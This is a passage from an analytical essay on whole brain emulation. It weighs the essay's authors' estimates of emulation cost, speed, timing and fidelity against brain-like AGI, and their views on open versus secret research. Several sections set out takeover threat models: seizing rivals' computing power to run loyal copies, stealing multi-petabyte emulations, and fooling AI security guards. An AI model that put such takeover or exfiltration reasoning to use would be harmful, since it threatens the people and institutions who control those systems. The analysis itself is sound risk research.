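Byrnes takes one of his examples from a book by the hypothalamus researcher Gareth Leng. While young animals suckle, their mother's oxytocin neurons all fire together every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into her blood, which releases milk. Yet no synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons. Leng writes that after the key experiments had defined the problem, it took another twenty years to explain the reflex. In his 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs, and both chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

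What these cells do can be described in a sentence, but rebuilding it from the properties of single neurons took decades, even though experimenters could reach the cells unusually easily and knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Dalrymple could answer that pulses minutes apart are too slow to be part of thinking, and that an emulated person does not need to release milk. But oxytocin also acts on other parts of the brain, and Byrnes works on questions like why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for it. If slow chemistry of this sort contributes to kindness or loyalty, an emulation without it could pass every test of quick thinking and still not be the person everybody trusted.

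Taste aversion is a better test of the claim that only fast processes matter. Someone who eats a new food and feels sick a few hours later will avoid it afterwards, but no aversion forms if the nausea comes within minutes or only after some days. According to Byrnes, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found in 2015 that a new taste sets off two chemical processes in the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one wears off after three hours and the other after eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds might be unable to make sense of their data.

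An emulation doesn't need to dislike bad oysters, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thought works in a similar way, since it seems easier to use an idea from three hours ago than one from yesterday. He half-remembers a paper on the mechanism but couldn't find it, so this is a hunch. The oyster example also doesn't show that modellers must understand what the chemistry is for, because longer recordings might reveal it anyway. Those recordings would take far more work, since an eight-hour window is 3,600 times as long as an eight-second one and the modellers would have to try many different histories within it.

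Nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, which is the most famous case but the least decisive. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know the details well. When a commenter took the worm as evidence that human emulation is far off, Byrnes answered that this was "less of a slam dunk" than it seemed, since Dalrymple had worked on the worm himself and remained hopeful. Thiergart blamed the slow progress partly on low investment and how few people were involved. More importantly, nobody has produced a faithful worm by reverse-engineering it either, so the failure counts against both that route and emulation.

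It does give good reason to start with a small worm before moving to larger brains. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who builds models of small animals' brains, told MIT's McGovern Institute that studying the worm is the most scientifically grounded path to emulation. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan wanted the worm emulation finished before anyone attempted larger brains, because some of the worm's learning happens in the proteins inside a neuron and takes hours. Dalrymple would presumably not object, since he listed finishing the worm when jacobjacob asked how he would start spending a billion dollars.

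Byrnes also has a more general reason for thinking reverse-engineering is the easier route. He suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of parts as kinds of circuits, so learning the parts instead of the circuits may not be quicker. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuits, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body. Genes work in combinations, so the true number could be higher. But if he is roughly right, a determined group could finish reverse-engineering the brain, and so could its rivals.

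### Copying the behaviour instead

Some people who agree that neuron-by-neuron modelling is hopeless would skip neuroscience almost entirely. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023) summarizes the plan of one such group, which included Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. They would film and record a mouse throughout its life and train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A member of the group explained under *8 examples* that enough data on a system's inputs and outputs contains indirect information about its internal structure, and that training can recover some of it. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Gwern's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* describes a variant that rebuilds a brain using a separate network for each region, with further training to match signals from the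 whole brain.

Byrnes didn't dispute this. He replied by mentioning a researcher in Indiana who raises chicks in fully controlled visual surroundings and trains AI models on what they saw. Other commenters objected. One asked what counts as the output of a brain, given that some brain activity may never show in behaviour. Another said that a language model trained on everything he had ever said might imitate him for a long time without thinking the way he does.

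In the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan, Jacobjacob asked him about training a large model to predict neural activity. Dalrymple thought this slightly better than training it on words, but said the model could still go wrong in situations unlike those in its data. This seems the most serious objection to the approach, because emulated safety researchers would constantly be in such situations. Much of the reason for preferring emulated people to other AI therefore doesn't apply to a trained imitation.

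A network that imitates a person wouldn't be hard to modify, either. Developers routinely retrain large language models toward new goals even though nobody can interpret the numbers inside them, and they could do the same to this network. So functional copying might well avoid reverse-engineering, as the group hopes, and still produce a mind that people can redesign.

### A connectome already on disk

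Both sides want to start by mapping a human brain. Byrnes expects this to be the slow and expensive part, with warehouses full of microscopes. In April, he argued that a map of the cortex would reveal little about how the cortex learns, because it mostly records what one person has learned. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help much more, by showing the circuits behind human drives. He would like scientists to understand those circuits first. Otherwise people may have the learning algorithm and want to build a compassionate AGI, but not know how. In a 2026 exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he still called emulation without understanding "totally impractical".

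The order of discovery also affects the race. If scientists understand the brain before anyone has scanned one, a company can start on brain-like AGI at once, while an emulation project still has years of scanning ahead. If complete human connectomes already exist by then, both can start at the same time. Byrnes thinks emulation still wouldn't win, but it might come close to a tie, and very good secrecy might then allow a few years with emulated people but no brain-like AGI. He thought it "not crazy" to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. Nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain, so a primate connectome in the 2020s now looks very unlikely.

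Byrnes gives four reasons why emulation might lag years behind brain-like AGI even if the connectome had already been mapped. One is that the best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. Someone building brain-like AGI can ignore this difference, but someone emulating a brain has to translate the person's memories into the new format and may lose some. Another is that scientists may go through a long period in which they understand most of the brain but not all of it. Engineers building brain-like AGI could fill the gaps with parts of their own design, but an emulation with the same gaps wouldn't be the person.

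The scan might also have left something out, such as information that neurons store through the activity of their genes. Byrnes believes that this accounts for only a small part of memory, if any. But such an omission could force the project to start again with someone else's brain, because scanning destroys the original. His remaining reason is that an adult's mind has adapted to a particular body and may cope badly without it. He isn't sure that this matters much, since people adapt to paralysis and to losing glands.

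Byrnes doesn't put his estimate in a formula, but the pieces fit together in a simple one. Let S be the number of years for which a project keeps its understanding of the brain secret, B the time that outsiders then need to build brain-like AGI, and L the time that the project itself needs to turn its understanding into a running emulation. If no other AGI arrives, the emulation-first period lasts

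S + B − L

years, or doesn't happen at all if this is zero or less. With invented values of three years for S, one for B and two for L, it lasts two years. If the project publishes immediately, S is zero, and emulated people come first only if outsiders take longer to build brain-like AGI than the project takes to finish the emulation. Byrnes expects the opposite.

Having a connectome on disk shortens L, but each of Byrnes's four reasons lengthens it. L is also the period when the project's own staff know how to build brain-like AGI but have no working emulation to show for their money. The good internal controls that Byrnes assumes would have to hold for that whole period, with no emulated people yet available to help.

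## A 2026 estimate that emulation would arrive after AGI

Byrnes's couple of years with emulated people would not happen if another kind of AGI arrived first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AGI will come first. It puts the first human emulation at least six months after AGI, and more likely over a year after. The nearest substitute for Byrnes's period would then be a moratorium on further AI development while emulated people catch up.

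A user called djbinder wrote the memo, according to PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*. He is almost certainly Damon Binder, since in *All of djbinder's Comments + Replies*, on a sister forum, he mentions a background in theoretical physics and someone calls him Damon. AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* describes Binder as a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving with a physics doctorate from Princeton, and Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* mentions that he works on biosecurity there. He takes most of his neuroscience from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, so his estimates are not independent of theirs.

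### Laboratory work that AI can't skip

Binder asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. He assumes the AI would do nearly all the thinking. For instance, it would correct the tracing of neurons through the images. At the pace of one recent project, people would need 300 billion hours to do this for a human brain. The remaining work is in the laboratory, and most of it has to happen in order.

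Functionalization comes first and takes 3 to 12 months. The learning rules are the hardest part. Microscopes that can show a synapse in detail work only on dead tissue, so nobody can watch one synapse change over a week. Instead, a laboratory would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, kill them after a set time and read out their molecular state. Each batch needs 1 to 3 months to mature. The project needs at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them, and Binder allows 3 to 6 months for this. Three or four batches would take up to a year.

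Nobody knows how many measurements this would require. At $30 to $100 each, a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Researchers worked out the classic learning rules for a single type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, but no one has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. The AI could simulate the molecules instead of growing cells. In one recent study, simulating ten seconds of a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits, took about 2,400 processor-core-hours, and learning takes minutes or hours. Binder thinks AI might make such simulations much cheaper, though it can't make neurons mature any faster.

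Next, the project would scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare the emulation's behaviour with that of real mice. This would take another two to four months. If the scan missed a molecule that matters, the team would have to start again with another mouse. Binder concedes that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to check. Two months is hardly long enough to find out whether a mouse's memories last. Binder also concedes that a cautious team might want to try monkeys.

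The human scan would take another two to four months. Technicians or robots would cut the brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, then swell, stain and photograph them. Binder estimates that this would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Factories now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, though they could build more while functionalization is under way. The 16,000 figure assumes that engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the finest existing tissue preparation. With the microscopes researchers now use for such fine work, the scan would take 900,000 microscope-years.

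Dalrymple's plan called for 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, or six million microscope-years. Part of the difference from Binder's estimate may come from how much chemistry the scan has to record. A microscope shows four to six kinds of protein in one pass, and current methods reach about 20 over several passes. If Dalrymple is right that dozens of kinds matter, Binder's scan needs more passes and better stains.

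Together, these steps take between 7 and 20 months. Binder rounds the lower figure down to six and says the total could "easily" exceed 12. This estimate seems reasonable as a minimum, because it depends on how fast cells grow and chemicals soak into tissue, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Binder counts from the arrival of AGI but says superintelligent AI removes the other bottlenecks, and an AI that merely matches human researchers might need years to get that far. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much, partly because people learn this kind of laboratory work through years of practice.

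Having a human connectome on disk would save only the last two to four months, though Byrnes hoped it might bring emulation close to a tie with brain-like AGI. Even that saving would require the scanners to have recorded the right molecules before anyone knew which ones they were. Binder thinks it very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AGI.

Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, whereas even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. In Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026), the forecasting site's users expect the first general AI system in October 2032, which fits Binder's view. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100 and meets a demanding definition.

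If those experts are right, Binder is wrong that the two sets of dates hardly overlap. Even then, Schons is forecasting the emulation of a generic brain, which Binder suspects would also be unable to learn. Emulating a trusted person who can do research would take longer.

### Memory and the price of an hour

The cost estimate starts from a fairly detailed model in the 2025 survey, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses but no lasting memory. A simple program would update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses. Binder measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. One H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this sort of work, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 of them.

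A neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of the updates are unnecessary. A better program leaves a synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculates in one step how far its state has faded since the last signal. Binder estimates that this cuts the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50. Storing numbers less precisely doubles the speed of each chip. Even after he adds the arithmetic for long-term learning, about 5,000 chips would be enough.

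But an idle synapse still has a strength and a history, and the chip needs both when the next signal arrives. Binder allows 32 bytes for each synapse, which comes to about 5 petabytes, or five million gigabytes. The less precise numbers reduce this to about 3.5 petabytes. Since an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, the emulation needs

3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip ≈ 44,000 chips,

or nearly nine times as many as the arithmetic does. Binder rounds this to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $80,000 an hour.

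This is his pessimistic case. He also gives a central estimate of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour, and an optimistic one of 10,000 chips and $20,000 an hour. Both assume that the builders can save memory by deleting many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to work in a simulation like this. In the main text he describes this deletion as a further saving that could push the number below the range, but he had already counted it in the appendix. So 40,000 looks like the better central estimate for H100s. Chips with more memory would lower the number, and 160-gigabyte chips would halve it.

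Schons also estimates that a human simulation would need 20,000 chips, with one to three petabytes of memory. He says the main computing problem is moving data in and out of memory quickly enough. Binder's more efficient program moves far less data, so its first limit is memory capacity.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which may make errors like the one about deleted synapses more likely. Binder says that the ideas are all his and that he edited the main text extensively. He added this note after Seth Herd commented that readers tend to dismiss posts written with AI unless the author explains how they used it. Herd called the memo "correct and important" and agreed that emulation is a bad investment for reducing the risk from AGI, but said almost nobody was reading the memo. Herd objected to the presentation, so the exchange provides no evidence that anyone else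 has checked the arithmetic.

The chips also limit how fast an emulated person can think. The program advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for everything else, including the exchange of signals. At ten times, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic.

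Despite that limit, ten times human speed may be possible if memory requires 40,000 chips anyway, because each chip would then have half as many neurons and need under six microseconds per step. But Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. Each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, while a single message takes about one microsecond to cross the network and back.

Binder compares the price with what a senior professional charges, about $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed would do an hour's worth of human work for $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. If those models can do the work, few people would pay for an emulation unless they specifically needed a human being.

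Such prices would restrain experimenters for a while. Running a thousand variants of an emulated mind to keep the best ten would take 20 million chips at Binder's central figure, half of the 40 million H100s' worth of AI computing power he expects the world to have at the end of 2026. Only governments and the largest companies could try it even on a much smaller scale.

This restraint would weaken if someone found a way to run the mind with less computation. Binder cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than Binder's emulation needs. Byrnes expects reverse-engineering to bring reductions of this kind. Another option is distillation, or training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Binder guesses that distillation would capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour but is much less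 confident that it would capture how their beliefs change over months. An experimenter selecting for programming ability may not care whether the copy stays faithful to the original person.

### An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules

Much of the hope for emulated people depends on knowing how the original behaved, but Binder doubts that a copy would be close enough for this to help. He distinguishes a neuron's moment-to-moment responses from the changes that experience makes over hours and days. The responses seem to tolerate a lot of damage, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The learning rules that govern the slower changes look more delicate. SSRI antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a small variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think.

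An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore talk sensibly and pass its first tests, then drift as someone might after years on a drug. Friends would still recognize the person, but their moods, learning and personality would have changed. Binder also thinks wrong rules could push the emulation into states that no living brain can enter, where nobody could predict its behaviour. Uploading a person may produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

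The drugs are imperfect evidence for his distinction. Benzodiazepines make people drowsy within an hour or so by strengthening a fast inhibitory signal, so they alter moment-to-moment responses as well as memory. Losing a piece of the brain is also very different from having slightly wrong chemistry in every cell. The fast part may be just as delicate, in which case emulation is harder than Binder thinks. Many people do take SSRIs for years and remain trustworthy, but a drug changes a few things in a brain that is otherwise right, while an early emulation could contain many small errors at once.

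Slow drift is the worst case for safety because it would appear after people had begun to rely on the emulation. Testers could run an emulation at five times human speed to see how the emulated person changes over two years, but the test would still take almost five months and, at $40,000 an hour, cost about $140 million.

Binder adds that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike an ordinary human life. He expects AI systems to be the safer choice, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort designing and testing it. He is probably right about the effort if AGI comes first. It is less clear that developers could see more inside a language model, since researchers could read every neuron of an emulation too, though they might not understand what they read.

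Some people would settle for a single emulation that AI builders could study as an example of human values, without putting it to work. Binder answers that language models already contain a rich picture of human morality, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. To be useful, the emulation would therefore have to teach researchers something that neither source can, and it would probably come too late for the first important decisions about AGI.

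### A moratorium that might collapse

Binder sees the best case for emulation in a world where governments have recognized the danger and halted further AI development. To find out what extra funding would achieve there, he imagines that the halt has the same chance h of collapsing in every month and that the emulation takes T months to build. The halt survives the build with probability e^(−hT). Suppose that early funding shortens the build by Δ months. This makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed in just those months, which has a probability of about

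hΔe^(−hT).

Arriving sooner makes little difference when h is very small, because the emulated people arrive in time anyway, or when h is very large, because they still arrive too late. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T. For a 12-month build, this is h = 1/12, which means the halt lasts a year on average and has a 37 percent chance of lasting through the build. Arriving 0.3 months sooner then raises the chance of arriving in time by 0.3/12 × 0.37, or about 0.9 percentage points. If the halt lasts five years on average, it has an 82 percent chance of lasting through the build, and the gain is 0.4 points.

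The figure of 0.3 months is a guess. Binder supposes that if AGI is five years away, everything the field learns before then will save one month afterwards, and that an extra $100 million would account for 30 percent of that month. He then takes a more typical gain of 0.3 percentage points and multiplies it by a 10 percent chance that emulated people are useful at all and a 10 percent chance that world politics permits a halt. He also assumes that getting emulated people in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. On these assumptions, $100 million reduces the risk by about three in a million. If the two 10 percent guesses were 30 percent, the reduction would be 27 in a million.

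These numbers measure the value of a modest early investment, not the value of emulation during a halt. A crash programme that cut the build from 12 months to six would raise the chance of finishing in time from 37 to 61 percent. Because h is constant in the model, a halt still in place when the build ends lasts another 12 months on average. In that time, each emulated person running at five times human speed could do five years of work on AI safety, which might be very valuable if the copies are faithful.

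The more serious difficulty is that the 12-month build depends on superintelligent AI, while the moratorium is supposed to stop AI before it becomes too dangerous. A moratorium early enough to be safe might leave the emulation project with much weaker help. If the build then took three years, and the moratorium still had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, the moratorium would outlast the build only 5 percent of the time. Binder has little hope of a much more stable moratorium. In his conversation with Forethought, he discusses why competition makes it hard to keep restraining economic growth once AI can do human work.

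He also leaves the possible harms of emulation out of his calculation, apart from estimating that the funding would hardly speed up AGI. Those harms could matter a great deal under a moratorium. As long as AI is cheap and improving, people have little reason to enlarge an emulated mind or replace its drives. Once governments stop AI from improving, a modified emulation might be the only way to get a better researcher, and the emulation researchers would already have worked out the brain's learning rules. A moratorium would therefore have to cover modified emulations and brain-like AGI too, or it would encourage the experiments that Byrnes fears.

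## Eckersley and Sandberg on open and closed emulation research

How many groups a moratorium would have to restrain depends partly on how freely emulation researchers share their methods. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) with Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. They ask what could make the technology catastrophic and which policies might make it safer. They conclude that open research makes the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They lean tentatively towards open science and free software.

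### Which part arrives last

An emulation needs fast enough computers, a scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, draws a random date for each and takes the latest:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

The hardware date is when a project with between $1 million and $1 billion can first buy enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. Sandberg assumes that serious scanning research begins within 30 years and takes ten years, give or take ten. He gives neuroscience a much wider spread because he thinks nobody can estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. In 100,000 runs, hardware came last 56 percent of the time, neuroscience 35 percent and scanning 8 percent. With older data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of runs and hardware in 32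 percent. He says the inputs are his own guesses, so these percentages aren't very informative. His account of what follows from each order is more useful.

If computing power comes last, people get plenty of warning, because researchers can emulate small animals while emulating a human brain is still too expensive. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come suddenly, in a field that outsiders have long dismissed and when computers are already cheap. Sandberg measures the surplus computing power by how many emulations a million dollars could run on the day the technology arrives. When hardware comes last, the number is at most one. In the other cases it is usually below 1,000 but can reach billions, although he isn't sure how seriously to take the extreme results.

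Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Binder's central estimate is that emulating one person would take 20,000 H100 chips. At about $30,000 per chip, that hardware would cost roughly $600 million today, which is already within Sandberg's range of budgets. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same hardware would cost about $300,000 in 2048, around Schons's hopeful date for a human emulation, and $600 million would buy enough for about 2,000 emulated people.

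They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because the first emulations would then come from more people. If thousands of scans are in storage when neuroscientists learn how to run them, thousands of different people can start at about the same time. A project may instead fill every available computer with copies of the first few people it scans if scanning is the last technology to be developed.

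Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) helps explain why a varied population might be safer. Eckersley pointed out that a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organization, so money alone doesn't bring power. But an emulated person with 1,000 times as many computers could make 1,000 times as many copies, which would all share the same goals and need little management. One risk he listed was that someone with a dangerous personality might gain power this way. Such a person would be less likely to dominate if thousands of others started at the same time.

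The two pieces of advice are hard to follow together. Storing scans early makes it more likely that neuroscience will come last, the scenario in which Sandberg expects sudden breakthroughs and a large surplus of computing power. The stored population would also be an odd sample of humanity, because current scanning methods work only on dead, preserved brains.

### Stealing computing power

Emulated people need processor time to live and work, so anyone who steals it gains a great deal. An intruder who takes over their computers can stop the emulations and run copies of somebody else. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilize world politics. They title one scenario "The Attacker Always Wins".

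Suppose two rival groups each run 1,000 emulated people, and one seizes half of the other's computers in a surprise attack. It can now run 1,500 people against 500, and its new copies are loyal from the start, whereas an army that captures a city has to govern people who resent it. Either group could gain this advantage by attacking first, so both have a reason to attack early, even if neither wants a war. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that emulations who fear one another may have this incentive, and that the attacks could escalate in unexpected ways. If most attacks fail, both sides can safely wait.

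### Security and the case for openness

If computers are secure, publishing the methods lets many groups run emulated people without those groups being able to steal from one another, so no single company or government ends up owning the whole emulated workforce. Outsiders might also notice a slightly wrong learning rule before a million copies depended on it. Eckersley made a related argument about AI in 2015, that private development at large companies might concentrate power in a small group. He thought more openness might reduce that risk, but wanted to weigh that benefit against any disadvantages.

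If computers are insecure, publishing emulation methods gives every skilled intruder a valuable use for the computers they break into. As an invented example, suppose that each group with the methods has a 1 percent chance per year of attempting a takeover. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 2 percent with two independent groups, but 87 percent with 200. Security matters so much because the world can survive frequent attempts if takeovers nearly always fail, but may not survive even one if the attacker always wins.

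Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards openness because they see some arguments that people can make computers secure. Eckersley didn't think this would be easy, and in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) he sided with the researchers who believed that engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up. Most devices leak information through the time a calculation takes, the power it uses and the radio signals it emits. Computers also contain many smaller computers designed in the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. Programmers can prove mathematically that a small program follows its specification, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as documented.

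These views are consistent, because engineers might build secure computers even if the existing ones are insecure. But openness then depends on somebody building them. Eckersley thought AI companies gave their researchers reasons to be first rather than to work on security, and an emulation company might well do the same.

Free software could also lead everyone to run emulated people on the same program. Eckersley said that a very widely used system can be hard to break into if people invest enough in its security, but one successful break-in would compromise every copy. He considered it an open question whether using a variety of systems would be safer. A similar problem could affect emulated security guards. An intruder who stole a copy of one could try thousands of lies on it until one worked, then use that lie on all the other copies.

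### Copying a stolen person

A single emulation would be a very large file. Binder's estimates range from about 3.5 to 5 petabytes, depending on how precisely the program stores its numbers. Four petabytes is 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits, so over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief would need

3.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 37 days. A 100-gigabit line would cut this to 3.7 days. Security staff who watch outgoing traffic ought to notice either, but a patient thief could use only 1 percent of the faster line and finish in about a year. An employee could also copy the file onto 134 disks of 30 terabytes each and drive away with them.

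The thief then has to run it. Four petabytes would fill the memory of 50,000 H100s, which would cost $100,000 an hour at Binder's rental price. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that a malicious user's electricity use and hardware purchases would make them "light up like a beacon on the map", except at the few giant data centres, which it says are constantly monitored.

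This is reassuring about lone criminals, because a private person could hardly hide the roughly 35 megawatts that the chips alone would use. But a government or large company could hide the chips among its other computers. On Binder's figures, 50,000 H100s are only about an eighth of one percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Carboncopies' argument is also weaker if processor time is easy to steal, because a thief doesn't have to pay for hardware or electricity.

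An emulation couldn't run at human speed on a few chips stolen from each of many data centres. In Binder's design, the chips exchange signals after every 100 microseconds of simulated time, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in 100 microseconds. At a hundredth of human speed, the chips could be up to 2,000 kilometres apart. That speed might be enough for studying a brain, but not for employing a person. An intruder who wanted a useful worker would do better to take over one large data centre, and wouldn't need to copy anything out if the emulation already ran there.

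### AI and computer security

AI could help defenders as well as intruders. Programmers already test software with fuzzers, tools that feed a program synthetic inputs to find ones that break its security. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that Google and Microsoft had used them very successfully, but that the tools at most institutions lagged far behind. Better AI might find and repair more security flaws. That wouldn't fix the old hardware he worried about, but it might make most break-ins much harder.

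An AI that guards a system can also be a weakness in it. Eckersley thought engineers might leave part of a system's security to AI that relies on learned habits instead of strict rules, and an intruder might fool it much as a con artist fools an employee. He thought people would learn whether AI defences are robust only by using them to protect valuable targets. An emulation project would be a very valuable target, so it would be a bad place to try them for the first time.

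If AGI arrives before emulation, as Binder expects, emulated people will face much better attackers than any that exist now. When Eckersley and Sandberg's paper was new, a contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, thought that a highly competent non-human AI could hack or enslave an upload relatively easily. AGI might also help engineers rebuild computers securely, so security could be much better or much worse by the time anyone runs an emulated person.

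This uncertainty gives researchers a reason to delay publishing the most dangerous methods. They can release a secret method later if computers become secure, but they can't withdraw one that thousands of people have downloaded. However, a small field makes slower progress and catches fewer mistakes when its members can't read one another's work.

### Methods, brain data and people

Researchers can share their methods without sharing everything else. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that emulating a brain takes both a scan of its wiring and a model to run it, and that even a perfect version of one is useless without the other. Researchers could therefore publish the model and keep the scans private, or do the reverse. A finished emulation of a particular person combines both, so it needs its own protection.

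Methods are the easiest of these to steal. The human genome, which has to specify the brain's learning rules along with the rest of the body, contains about 750 megabytes of information, and a file of that size would cross a 10-gigabit line in 0.6 seconds. A scientist's description of the rules could be longer, but a thief could still copy it before anyone noticed. Insecure computers would undermine secrecy as well as openness, since a closed project might keep its methods from honest critics but not from the best attackers. Staff could work on machines with no network connection, but they could still leak the methods, and Byrnes doubts that people can keep such secrets for long.

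Even perfect computer security wouldn't make it safe to publish every method. The danger Byrnes describes would remain, because someone could read the brain's learning rules in a journal and use them without breaking into anything. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that even the last missing pieces of information would probably be harmful, because they would unlock a powerful emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument for openness is therefore weakest for the learning rules. It is much stronger for security software, where outside checks help most, and for better microscopes and tracing software, which reveal little about how a brain learns. Publishing the scanning methods and holding back the learning rules would also fit their advice to scan brains before understanding them.

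Brain data can become more dangerous with time. Sharing a fly's scan puts no person at risk, but a human scan is different. If one were released in 2035, it might be a huge file that nobody could run, but if the methods arrived in 2050, everyone who had kept a copy could run that person. The project would have to protect the scan for as long as it existed. The large starting population that Eckersley and Sandberg favour would require thousands of these files, and each would be worth stealing.

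Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, which quotes Sandberg, warns that people might make illegal copies of digital minds and that ownership of brain scans could be disputed. Researchers can publish their methods without publishing the people they emulate, just as cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret. Encryption could protect an emulated person in storage, but it would be harder to use while the emulation was running. Eckersley noted in 2015 that companies often encrypt data on its way to their servers but leave it unencrypted during processing because this is more convenient. If an emulation project did the same, an intruder could copy an emulated person while it was running and ignore any limits the project had set on modification.

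## Benson-Tilsen's case against emulation research, and whether a secret project could work

Eckersley and Sandberg asked how people should share emulation technology once it works. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who would like to delay AGI for as long as possible, thinks most of the harm would come earlier. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), he argues that researchers would have to produce partial brain emulations before a human one, and that AI developers would use the partial ones to build AGI sooner. He thinks AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, so he concludes that emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, which he considers unlikely.

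Benson-Tilsen does not object to a finished emulation. He hopes that an emulated person would make themselves more intelligent and then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. They might damage their own values or become corrupted by power, but he would accept that risk because he considers AGI so dangerous. His best case therefore depends on modifying an emulated mind, which Byrnes worries about, though here the emulated person would make the changes. Even full success might do harm if a commenter is right that the most amplified minds would have far more power than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

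Suppose that partial results raise the risk of extinction by H, that a finished emulation would lower it by V, and that a project which gets as far as partial results has a chance p of finishing in time. The partial results come first, so their harm occurs whether or not the project finishes. The project reduces the risk overall only if

pV > H.

If H is one percentage point and V is 20 (both invented numbers), p has to be above 5 percent. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone should think V is large, which makes the research look worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. So Benson-Tilsen also has to show that success is very unlikely or that partial results are very harmful, and he argues for both.

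### Why partial emulations would come first

Benson-Tilsen would count even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron as a partial emulation, so a partial emulation needn't speak, think or resemble a person. He doesn't expect ordinary neuroscience to produce many partial emulations soon, but a project that aims to emulate a whole person has to produce them.

He expects many partial stages because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Some regions are hard to reach, and some cell types are rare. Some processes take milliseconds and others take days. A scanner that covers a whole brain also usually shows less detail than one that covers a tiny part of it. For an emulation to arrive without these stages, researchers would have to learn almost nothing about the brain for 95 percent of the programme, perhaps because they were still building the scanner, and then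 get all the data at once. He thinks this is possible but very unlikely.

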